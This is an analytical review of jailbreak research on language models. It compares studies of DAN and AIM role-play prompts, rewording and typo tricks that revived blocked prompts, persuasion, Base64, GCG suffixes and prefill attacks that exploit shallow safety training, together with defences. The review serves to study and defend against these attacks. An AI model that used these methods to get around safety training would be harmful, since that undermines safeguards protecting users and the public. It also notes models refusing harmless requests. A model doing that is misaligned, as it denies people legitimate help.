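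Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat up to late April 2023. Nearly all of them (97%) involved some kind of pretence, such as a character or a fictional experiment. The researchers combined each prompt with 40 questions on eight topics that OpenAI prohibited, sent every combination five times to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. Success fell from 87.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 74.6% on GPT-4. (The paper's text gives 87.2% as GPT-4's rate, but its counts show that the figure belongs to GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

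Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found no drop in attack success from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They gathered 1,405 jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and other sites and grouped similar ones together. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and tried these 55 on 390 questions about 13 prohibited topics, five times each. Average success was 68.5% on the March 2023 version of each model.

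Part of the disagreement comes from the test questions. Both sets include topics that OpenAI's policies prohibited but its models discussed freely, and a model can't show better resistance to jailbreaks on questions it never refused. In Liu and colleagues' test, both models answered every question about political campaigning and government decisions. In Shen and colleagues' test, GPT-4 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without any jailbreak.

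| Test | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | All eight topics | 87.2% | 74.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Without the two unrestricted topics | 82.9% | 66.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | All 13 topics | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | Six topics that both models usually refused | 59.7% | 55.0% |

The last row covers the six topics on which each model answered fewer than a quarter of the questions when asked plainly: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations. GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these topics and slightly worse on the other seven, and the differences cancelled out in the average.

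That still leaves a fall of 17 points in one test and 5 in the other. The choice of prompts may explain some of it. Shen and colleagues included the latest prompt from each of their groups, so at least 11 of the 55 prompts appeared after OpenAI had finished both models. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4 to refuse those particular prompts.

The judges also differed. Liu and colleagues used people, while Shen and colleagues used a language model, according to *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024). A judge that makes the same mistakes on both models shrinks the measured difference between them. For example, if it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, a true fall of 17 points would be measured as about 10. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run both sets of prompts on both models and score the answers with a single judge.

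The only finding common to both tests is that the best prompts still worked on GPT-4. Five of the 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Recognising a prompt or settling the conflict

A known jailbreak may stop working just because the model has learned to recognise it. The model resolves the conflict between objectives only if it refuses the harmful request while still following the harmless instructions around it.

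Two checks help to show whether a model refuses AIM prompts because it merely recognises AIM or because refusing harmful requests now takes priority over its competing objectives. The first is to place a harmless question inside AIM, which a model that merely recognises the prompt should refuse and a model that prioritises refusing harmful requests should answer. The second is to reword AIM and ask a harmful question. Rewording should make the first model vulnerable again, while the second should keep refusing whatever the wording.

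Wei and colleagues paired every attack with a simple, harmless question whose answer was a unicorn. Claude v1.3 refused to answer it inside the AIM and Evil Confidant prompts, which suggests that it had learned to reject these characters whatever the user wanted. It answered correctly inside both Developer Mode prompts, yet refused all 32 harmful requests in one and 29 in the other. A model should behave this way once training has resolved the conflict between its objectives, though a single harmless question is weak evidence. The improvement did not extend to every attack. Claude v1.3 still answered five harmful requests under refusal suppression and eight under the rule requiring short words.

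Liu and colleagues found that version 5.0 of the DAN prompt succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196 and version 9.0 in all 200. They think OpenAI had noticed the older wording and begun to block it. If so, users restored the attack by rewriting the same character, without a new principle. But the later versions may simply have been better written. Liu and colleagues did not test version 5.0 on an earlier model, so they could not show that it had once worked better.

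Some users behaved as if OpenAI was watching for particular prompts. Shen and colleagues found Discord members asking others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. The oldest DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching against it.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two dated versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked 100 sensitive questions with and without the AIM jailbreak and labelled the answers by hand.

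| Model and prompt | Answered in March | Answered in June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, AIM | 100% | 96% |

AIM's success rate on GPT-4 fell by more than half within three months, while the attack still worked almost every time on GPT-3.5. Both versions of GPT-4 had the same name, so an application that called the model by that name could have become harder to jailbreak without its developer changing anything.

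The GPT-4 update need not have targeted AIM, because the model also refused plain questions more often. In the formula for refusal under a KL penalty, raising the reward for refusing by a fixed amount multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor on every prompt. GPT-4's odds of refusing rose about fivefold on plain questions (from 79/21 to 95/5) and about eightfold with AIM (from 22/78 to 69/31). These factors are rough, because they average over very different questions and GPT-4 answered only five plain questions in June, but a general shift toward refusal could explain most of the fall in AIM's success.

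GPT-4 also followed instructions less often. Chen and colleagues told it not to say sorry or call itself an AI when responding to the sensitive questions, and it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. Refusal suppression relies mainly on instructions like these, so a model that ignores them should resist that attack better.

But the June version was also worse at following harmless instructions. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, GPT-4's success rate dropped from 99.5% to 0.5%. The drop exaggerates the problem, because the June version did use the brackets but capitalised the answer, which the researchers counted as a failure. Even so, GPT-4 may have resisted AIM partly because it followed detailed instructions of every kind less closely. That would make it more likely to refuse the jailbreak but less useful to ordinary users. Chen and colleagues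 didn't put harmless questions inside AIM, so their results can't show whether GPT-4 had also learned to recognise the prompt.

### GPT-3.5 in November 2023

OpenAI's next version of GPT-3.5 changed very differently. Shen and colleagues tested three 2023 snapshots with their original prompts and 129 less common ones from outside the 11 largest groups.

| Prompts | March | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
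| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| 55 common prompts, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Best of the 55 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| 129 less common prompts, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Best of the 129 | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

The November version answered plain questions as often as its predecessors, but adding a common jailbreak now made an answer much less likely. A general shift toward refusal cannot explain this, because it would have reduced answers to plain questions too. Shen and colleagues then took jailbreak prompts that had stopped working and replaced the harmful question with the sum 1 + 1. The model still refused, so it was reacting to the jailbreak rather than the question.

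The less common prompts kept slightly more of their effectiveness, and three of them still succeeded over 80% of the time. This also fits the explanation that the models learned to recognize particular prompts, since OpenAI was more likely to have seen the popular ones.

Changing the prompts' wording restored some of their lost success. The researchers translated the 55 prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model paraphrase them, or added random typing errors. Average success rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7% when a tenth of its words had typing errors. A few misspellings don't change the character the model is told to play or the rules it is told to follow, so if training had resolved the conflict between the model's objectives, the model should have kept refusing.

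But the recovery was partial. The best of these averages was still slightly below the 41.6% for plain questions, so a typical reworded prompt worked no better than using no jailbreak. Beating a prompt's original score also took between seven and ten rewordings on average, so some of the apparent recovery may come from repeated attempts.

Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard, which could have been safety training or an external filter. It was probably not OpenAI's public moderation filter, which lowered average success by only 9 points when they applied it to the March version, compared with the fall of more than 50 points between June and November.

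A filter designed to spot jailbreaks could have caused the biggest measured fall in attack success of 2023. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested one such filter, Prompt-Guard, on eight models. It cut the success rate of almost every attack based on human-written jailbreaks to zero. But TAP, an automated attack that composes new prompts, still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 64% without the filter. The fall is therefore weak evidence about safety training, since the model itself may not have changed much.

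The same reversal appeared in an open model, Meta's Llama 3. Chu and colleagues found that it answered 39% of their questions when they were asked plainly and none when they were placed inside the AIM jailbreak. Since they ran the model themselves and tested filters separately, the refusals more likely came from training than from a filter. Developers could evidently train a model to reject a familiar jailbreak even when it would have answered the same question asked plainly.

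### Old and rewritten prompts after the updates

Takemoto used the same 390 questions and the same three snapshots of GPT-3.5, but tried 24 human-written jailbreaks on each question and counted a success if any of them worked. On this measure, the success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November.

The 51.3% is the share of questions on which at least one of 24 prompts worked, while the 10.3% that Shen and colleagues found for the same version is the success rate of a single prompt. If each prompt had an independent 10.3% chance on every question, at least one would have worked on 93% of them. The actual share was lower because the old prompts tended to work on the same easy questions. At least one worked on every question about political lobbying and legal advice, but on only 7% of those about fraud. On the six topics that the models usually refused in the earlier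 test, at least one worked on about 14% of questions.

By late 2023, published jailbreaks had lost most of their value against GPT-3.5 on the topics that mattered. Against GPT-4, they had become less effective than asking plainly, getting answers to 35.4% of the questions, compared with 46.9% when each question was asked plainly up to 25 times.

Takemoto's own attack succeeded much more often. It has the target model soften the wording of a question, then tries the reworded question on the same model, up to 25 times. It succeeded on more than 80% of questions with each of the three GPT-3.5 snapshots. In November, it succeeded on about 74% of the questions on the six guarded topics.

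This is good evidence that the November version was still easy to jailbreak, but not that competing objectives were the reason. The attack works by making the request look milder, which is closer to mismatched generalization, and a softened question contains no instruction that conflicts with refusing. Takemoto also points out that repeated softening can change what the question means, in which case the model may be answering a less harmful question than the original.

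A comparison with Google's Gemini Pro helps to show what OpenAI's repairs had achieved. On a separate set of 50 harmful requests, Takemoto obtained these results with late-2023 versions of the models:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old human-written jailbreaks | 8% | 2% | 58% |
| Softened wording | 80% | 88% | 72% |

OpenAI's models were far harder than Gemini Pro to break with old jailbreaks, but slightly easier to break with new wording. This pattern makes more sense if OpenAI's fixes mostly targeted familiar prompts, or the kind of role-play those prompts contain. A general improvement in refusing harmful requests should have given its models an advantage against both kinds of attack.

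Takemoto also tested a defence that surrounds the user's message with reminders to answer responsibly, which compete with the jailbreak's instructions. On the November version of GPT-3.5, this cut the success rate of the old jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, about the same as for plain questions with the reminders in place. The success rate of softened questions fell only from 81.0% to 75.4%. The reminders seem to offset an instruction to misbehave, but they do little when the request contains nothing obviously wrong.

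Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks every two weeks, and their tests spanned another update. On February 16, 2024, OpenAI switched the name GPT-3.5 Turbo from the June 2023 version to a newer one. AIM and two Developer Mode prompts, which had worked well until then, lost most of their effect, as did most attacks that disguise the request through encoding or translation. The name GPT-4 still referred to its June 2023 version, and results on that model barely changed. The drop on GPT-3.5 therefore probably came from the switch rather than from a change in how the researchers ran their tests.

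The success rates in this study are less trustworthy than the changes over time. Chu and colleagues put AIM at 62% on the June version of GPT-4, twice the 31% that Chen and colleagues had found with different questions. Chu and colleagues' judge may explain part of the difference. It agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of their own answers, but *JailMeter* (2026) tested it on another set and found that only 29% of the answers it counted as successes were real successes. It tended to count any agreeable reply as a success, even one that lacked what the user had asked for. Such a judge overstates success but can still detect when a model switches from agreeing to refusing.

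Three adaptive attacks remained fairly effective after the February switch. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, use one language model to keep revising a prompt in response to the target's answers. The third, GPTFuzz, starts from human-written jailbreaks and mutates them at random. GPTFuzz's result is the most relevant to competing objectives, because its starting prompts include the kind of role-play that the update had blocked. If altered copies still worked, the update had probably taught the model to recognize the wording better than the tactic. But the mutations could also have introduced different tactics, and Chu and colleagues did not record which principle each successful prompt relied on.

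## The effect of model size apart from retraining

The comparisons from 2023 used models that differed in both size and safety training. In 2022, Anthropic had already built models in three sizes, using the same training methods at each size. Later studies have mostly used families of open models, which a developer releases in several sizes. Even within a family, outsiders can rarely check that every size had the same safety training.

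### People attacking models of three sizes

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers to get Anthropic's models to say offensive or harmful things. The models had 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, with four versions of each size. The workers didn't know which model they were attacking. They made 38,961 attempts and rated their own success from 0 to 4. A preference model, trained to predict which replies people find less harmful, also scored the worst reply in each conversation.

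| Version | Safety measure | Trend in harmlessness score as size grew |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Flat |
| Prompted | 14 examples of good conversations placed before the user's text | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The preference model picks the least harmful of 16 replies | Flat |
| Human-feedback training | Reinforcement learning to maximise the preference model's score | Larger models were harder to attack |

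The trend for human-feedback training is the paper's best-known result, but it appears only in the preference model's scores. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The preference model's scores are doubtful evidence because these models were trained to maximise them, and a larger model may simply have been better at doing so. The attackers' ratings are not very reliable either. Reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations agreed poorly on which attacks had succeeded (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement).

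The preference model used in training also grew with the chatbot. A 52-billion-parameter chatbot learned from a 52-billion-parameter preference model, so its advantage could have come from a more accurate reward.

Most of the attacks were requests for things like insults and violent advice. Anthropic's staff did find that a model trained on human feedback would play a malevolent character when told to, an early role-play attack that exploits competing objectives. But they found this in informal tests, and the released data does not include it. The scaling trend therefore provides little evidence about attacks that exploit competing objectives.

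*HarmBench* (2024) contradicted even the general trend. It used four attack methods to test six families of open models, now old, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness within families. Robustness differed substantially between families, which suggests that training data and methods mattered far more than size.

### Size with and without adversarial training

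Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran a larger experiment in which they controlled the training. They worked mainly with classifiers, models that sort text into categories, because scoring an attack on a classifier doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. They finetuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion.

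The three attacks each added a short string of tokens to the end of the text. One chose the tokens at random. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) used the model's gradients to find tokens that pushed it toward the wrong answer, and BEAST built a string one token at a time without gradients.

In models without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models classified film reviews as positive or negative, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

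The researchers then used adversarial training, which adds attacked examples, labeled with the right answers, to the training data. Five rounds cut GCG's success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level, so they learned more from each example. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and larger models needed more in total than small ones to become equally robust. Models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but their lead did not grow.

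Larger models also generalized better to a slightly different attack. The researchers trained models against strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning.

At every model size tested, attack success would rise if the attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage, though that extrapolates well beyond their data.

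A spam classifier has no user instructions to follow, so no instruction can compete with its safety training. These results are therefore about coverage, or how far protection learned on some inputs extends to others. The one experiment with chat models is closer to jailbreaking. On harmful questions that each model had refused before the attack, GCG's success rate fell steadily as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike the classifiers, these models came with safety training from Alibaba. Howe and colleagues think the larger models had learned more from it. This fits their other results, but they could not test it directly.

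### Two opposing effects of capability

A more capable model is better at recognising a harmful request inside a story or role-play, and also better at following the attacker's instructions. In the formula for refusal under a KL penalty, better recognition can enlarge the reward gap on attacked prompts, while following instructions more closely can make refusal rarer under the reference model.

In the earlier worked example, the reference model refused 0.1% of the time after the injected prefix, and a reward gap of 8β raised this to 75%. Suppose a larger reference model follows the prefix more faithfully and refuses only 0.01% of the time. With the same gap, the trained model would refuse about 23% of the time. If better recognition also widened the gap by 2.3β, refusal would return to 75%, and any further widening would make the larger model safer than the smaller one. The formula doesn't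 show which effect grows faster.

The clearest example of capability creating a weakness is Base64 encoding. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests this way, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of them and GPT-4 to 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 6%. The other 91% of its answers were unclear because it could not decode the requests, and it also failed on a harmless encoded question. Like the other 2023 comparisons, this one does not isolate size, but the attack can only work on a model that can decode the request.

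Base64 jailbreaks exploit a gap in what safety training covers, so the result supports Wei and colleagues' warning that scale can worsen mismatched generalization. It provides little evidence about competing objectives.

Persuasion may also work better on more capable models. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using 40 techniques from social science, such as appeals to logic or authority. Within three passes through all 40 techniques, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 86% of 50 test requests and GPT-4 to 88%. The researchers suggest that a more capable and helpful model understands persuasion better and responds to it more.

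But the difference between 86% and 88% is a single request, and after ten trials the attack had succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 (94%) than on GPT-4 (92%). The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater capability gave it no visible protection. Two Claude models gave no harmful answers within three trials, so susceptibility to persuasion evidently depended on more than capability. Zeng and colleagues suggest Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training as a possible reason.

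Those models are long out of date, but the tactic still works on newer ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), persuasion was the most effective attack on Claude Fable 5.1, the newest model tested. Persuasion is mostly a problem of coverage, because a false reason makes the request look acceptable. But an invented emergency can also appeal to the model's training to be helpful, so persuasion can involve competing objectives too.

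A large model may also look robust because its attacker is weak. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairings of attacking and target language models and found that attacks succeeded less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. If researchers use the same attacking model against every size of target, some of the decline in attack success they measure may disappear when attackers switch to more capable models too.

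### What a successful jailbreak is worth

Capability also affects how useful a jailbroken answer is. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly on biology, with and without 28 jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they kept the best result from ten ways of asking.

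Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. These losses would reduce a normal score of 60 to about 40 and 55, respectively.

Much of the difference comes from whether a model can decode ciphers. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could read some that Haiku 4.5 could not. For jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play and injected instructions, the loss of ability was already in single digits for Sonnet 4, a model between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in capability. An attacker who uses a competing-objectives jailbreak therefore loses very little of a capable model's ability.

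These figures measure the quality of a jailbroken model's answers, not how often a jailbreak overcomes a refusal, so they are not evidence that larger models are easier or harder to jailbreak. They also do not isolate the effect of size, because thinking effort adds computation when a model answers and the models differ in their training.

The share of its ability that a model retains when jailbroken affects how much harm a given attack success rate represents. If harm is proportional to both the success rate and the share of ability retained, the success rate would have to fall by more than a quarter from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 to offset the better answers (0.669/0.923 is about 0.72). Opus 4.6 also has more knowledge to begin with, so the fall would need to be even larger.

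### Repeated attempts

The chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with repeated independent tries at a single request, but the average across many requests falls more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a formula for this average when the number of tries, k, is large:

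1 − Πₖ ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Πₖ is the probability of at least one harmful answer in k tries, averaged over requests, and C is a constant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the attack's failure rate falls only as a power of k. If even the safest request has a fixed chance of a harmful answer on each try, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. A smaller exponent ν means that more requests lie close to the safest level.

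For example, with C = 1 and ν = 0.3, setting μ to 0.01 gives every request at least about a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try.

| Tries | Success with μ = 0 | Success with μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 87% | over 99.99% |

When μ is zero, making ten times as many attempts halves the number of requests on which an attacker fails. The attacker fails on almost no requests after a thousand attempts if μ is 0.01.

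Halder and colleagues found the slow growth in open models without an attack, and faster growth when they added strings found by GCG or a similar automated method. Under attack, growth stayed slow in a stronger OpenAI model but not in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Slow growth under attack would be an important benefit of capability if it came from scale, but the two models also had different makers and safety training. The injected strings were also mostly gibberish, so the difference may not apply to role-play or prefix injection.

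Biroli (2026) argues instead, in *Escaping Alignment*, that the apparent switch to exponential growth could come from the size of the test set. Any finite set of test requests has a hardest one, and once only the hardest few remain, the failure rate falls exponentially whatever the underlying law. Biroli also finds that the power law is not exact, since its exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. For both reasons, extrapolating from a few hundred tries is risky.

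### The same jailbreaks on small and large models

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) is the most direct test of how model size affects the kind of attack that Wei and colleagues described. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates, including prompts from the DAN collection. Most of the models are not recent; the Qwen and Llama families date from 2024.

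The last column below shows how many times the template multiplied the odds of a harmful answer.

| Model | Plain request | In a template | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6 |

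Larger models resisted the templates much better, but they also refused plain requests more often. On a logarithmic scale, 70% to 77% of the drop in the odds of compliance between the smallest and largest models in each family also appeared without a jailbreak, so the templates' own effect on compliance weakened only a little.

They may have lost even less than the table suggests. Large models answer so few plain requests that a few false alarms from the judge can noticeably inflate the measured rate, which makes the template's effect look smaller. Pal assumes that the judge missed 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and calculates that the average effect across all twelve models would then be almost identical for small and large ones.

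The KL formula predicts this pattern if larger models have a bigger reward gap in favor of refusing harmful requests in general. The template would still multiply the odds of a harmful answer by about the same amount, but those odds would start lower. On this reading, scale makes the model more likely to refuse without weakening the conflict between objectives.

The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of size. Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and the large ones through hosted services, with different sampling settings. The 70B Llama model belongs to a different generation from the smaller two. Some of the templates also rely on persuasion or false logic, so the average covers more than competing-objectives attacks.

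Other results are less favourable to large models. *JailBound* (2026) found that attack success peaked at intermediate sizes, at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Google's Gemma. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), multi-turn attacks succeeded on every request against both a 12-billion-parameter model and a 675-billion-parameter one, and size did not correlate significantly with success across ten models (ρ = −0.12, p = 0.74). Those models came from eight developers, so differences in training could have hidden an effect of size. In Pal's data, template attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time against Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, less than half the rate for the similarly sized Llama 3.2 3B, though Phi's advantage depends on how the judge scores incoherent answers.

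Chance can also produce differences between sizes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made 150 models by giving 75 publicly released pretrained models, each with a billion parameters, the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. When two models had the same pretraining data but different random seeds, which changed their starting parameters and the order of the data, the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% when the two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of the safety data. In a comparison that uses one prompt and one model per size, this variation could easily look like an effect of scale. Averages over many prompts, like Pal's, are safer, but they still depend on one training run per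 size.

The evidence therefore fits the weakest reading of Wei and colleagues' argument, that scale alone does not guarantee protection. In some families, a larger model is considerably harder to jailbreak with a given conflict-based prompt, mainly because it refuses more reliably in general. The prompt still raises the odds of a harmful answer several times over. How much that matters depends on the starting rate. In Qwen2.5 72B, an eightfold increase in the odds raised the rate from 1.8% to 12.6%, but the same increase would raise a rate of 0.01% to only about 0.08%.

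## Attacks that fix the first words of the answer

Prefix injection works because pretraining makes a refusal unlikely once an answer has begun by agreeing to help. Some interfaces let an attacker write that opening directly into the model's answer instead of asking the model to produce it. This is called prefill.

### How the probability of refusal collapses

Each token's probability depends on everything before it, including the answer so far, so the probability of a harmful answer h, made up of tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, is a product:

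π(h|x) = π(h₁|x) × π(h₂|x, h₁) × π(h₃|x, h₁, h₂) × …

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) describes the extreme case, in which the first harmful token has probability zero and every later one has probability one given the tokens before it. Such a model never gives the harmful answer by itself, but always gives it once someone supplies the first token.

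They found a milder version of this in Llama 2 7B chat, now long out of date. They took 330 harmful requests, generated harmful answers with a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had Llama continue from the opening tokens of each answer. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42% with five tokens supplied and 57% with forty, so most of the increase came from the first five.

Prefix injection depends on the model writing the requested opening. Its success rate is roughly the probability that the model does so, multiplied by the probability that it then continues into a harmful answer. If these are 10% and 60%, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. Prefill sets the first probability to 100%, which raises the success rate to 60%.

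A developer can therefore stop prefix injection without making prefill attacks less effective. In prefix injection, the request for a particular opening is visible in the prompt, so a model can learn to refuse such prompts from the first token, as Claude v1.3 did in the 2023 tests. With prefill, the prompt may contain only an ordinary harmful request, and the answer has already passed the point where the model would usually refuse.

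### Why safety training stops after a few words

Qi and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B chat with its pretrained base model. They gave both models the same harmful answers and measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed at each position. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Google's Gemma 7B showed the same pattern.

A pretrained model tends to continue an answer in line with its opening, even when that opening is a refusal. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 14.4% when researchers started its answers with a brief apology, and to 2.1% when the apology also said that it could not help. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Llama 2 7B chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with one of two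 stock phrases.

Qi and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to the training examples. People who write example answers have no natural reason to start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to answers the model writes itself, and a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful start to penalise.

The formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty holds after any opening h. The ideal model's odds of breaking off and refusing are therefore the reference model's odds after h, multiplied by exp(reward gap / β), where the gap is now between complete answers that begin with h. If the reward favours the answers that break off and refuse, the ideal model has some protection however long the opening is.

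A real model falls short of the ideal by β KL( π ‖ π* ), and this divergence is a sum over positions in the answer:

KL( π ‖ π* ) = Σ E[ KL( π(next token | x, h) ‖ π*(next token | x, h) ) ]

Here h is the answer so far, and E averages over answers that the model itself writes. If an opening appears in one answer in a million, an error after it gets a millionth of the weight it would get if every answer began that way. Prefill forces the answer to begin with such an opening, so the attack creates a situation to which the objective gives almost no weight. This makes prefill partly a problem of coverage. Pretraining still matters because it largely determines what the model does where safety training has had little effect.

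*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* offers a related explanation, in which the effects of safety training are concentrated on early tokens because models tend to continue an answer in keeping with how it began. Presumably, once training has changed the opening, the later tokens follow from it and need little correction.

A finetuning experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the view that the first words of an answer matter for safety. Training Llama 2 7B chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from about 1.5% to 88.9%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. This penalty resembles the KL penalty that Wei and colleagues blamed for jailbreaks, but here it protected safety because it kept the model close to a version that already refused harmful requests.

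### Training a model to turn back

To extend the protection beyond the first words of the answer, Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples from harmful answers and refusals. Half the time, training used the refusal alone. Otherwise, the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The researchers also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep it from becoming less helpful.

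| Attack on Llama 2 7B chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

GCG searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely, and varied sampling sometimes produces such an opening by chance. Both attacks succeeded less often after the training, which included neither of them. This suggests that the training did more than teach the model to recognise prefills. The model remained nearly as helpful on ordinary requests, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

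These results favour the view that prefill worked mainly because training had not covered it. If refusing after an agreeable start were incompatible with being a capable model, a few hundred examples should not have achieved so much with so little loss of capability. But the researchers did not check whether the model still obeyed harmless requests for a particular opening, where a conflict would be most likely to appear. They also used a fixed set of prefills, each the start of a straightforward harmful answer, and did not test an attacker who searches for an opening that still works. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, co-author Prateek Mittal calls deeper safety training necessary but not sufficient.

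Later work tried a different method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimization with a version that presents the training examples in planned stages. It measures how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this measure averaged 3.3 across three models with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also resisted prefill attacks better. This suggests that standard preference training still leaves protection shallow, but that developers can deepen it without changing pretraining.

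### Prefill on open models in 2026

Developers of open models had not solved the problem by early 2026. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and wrote five versions of each prefill per request. An answer counted as a success only if two automated judges rated it harmful.

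Among six large, recent models, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on over 90% of requests for four, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. It succeeded on 74% for GLM-4.7 and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. When an attack counted as successful if any of the 23 kinds of prefill worked, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

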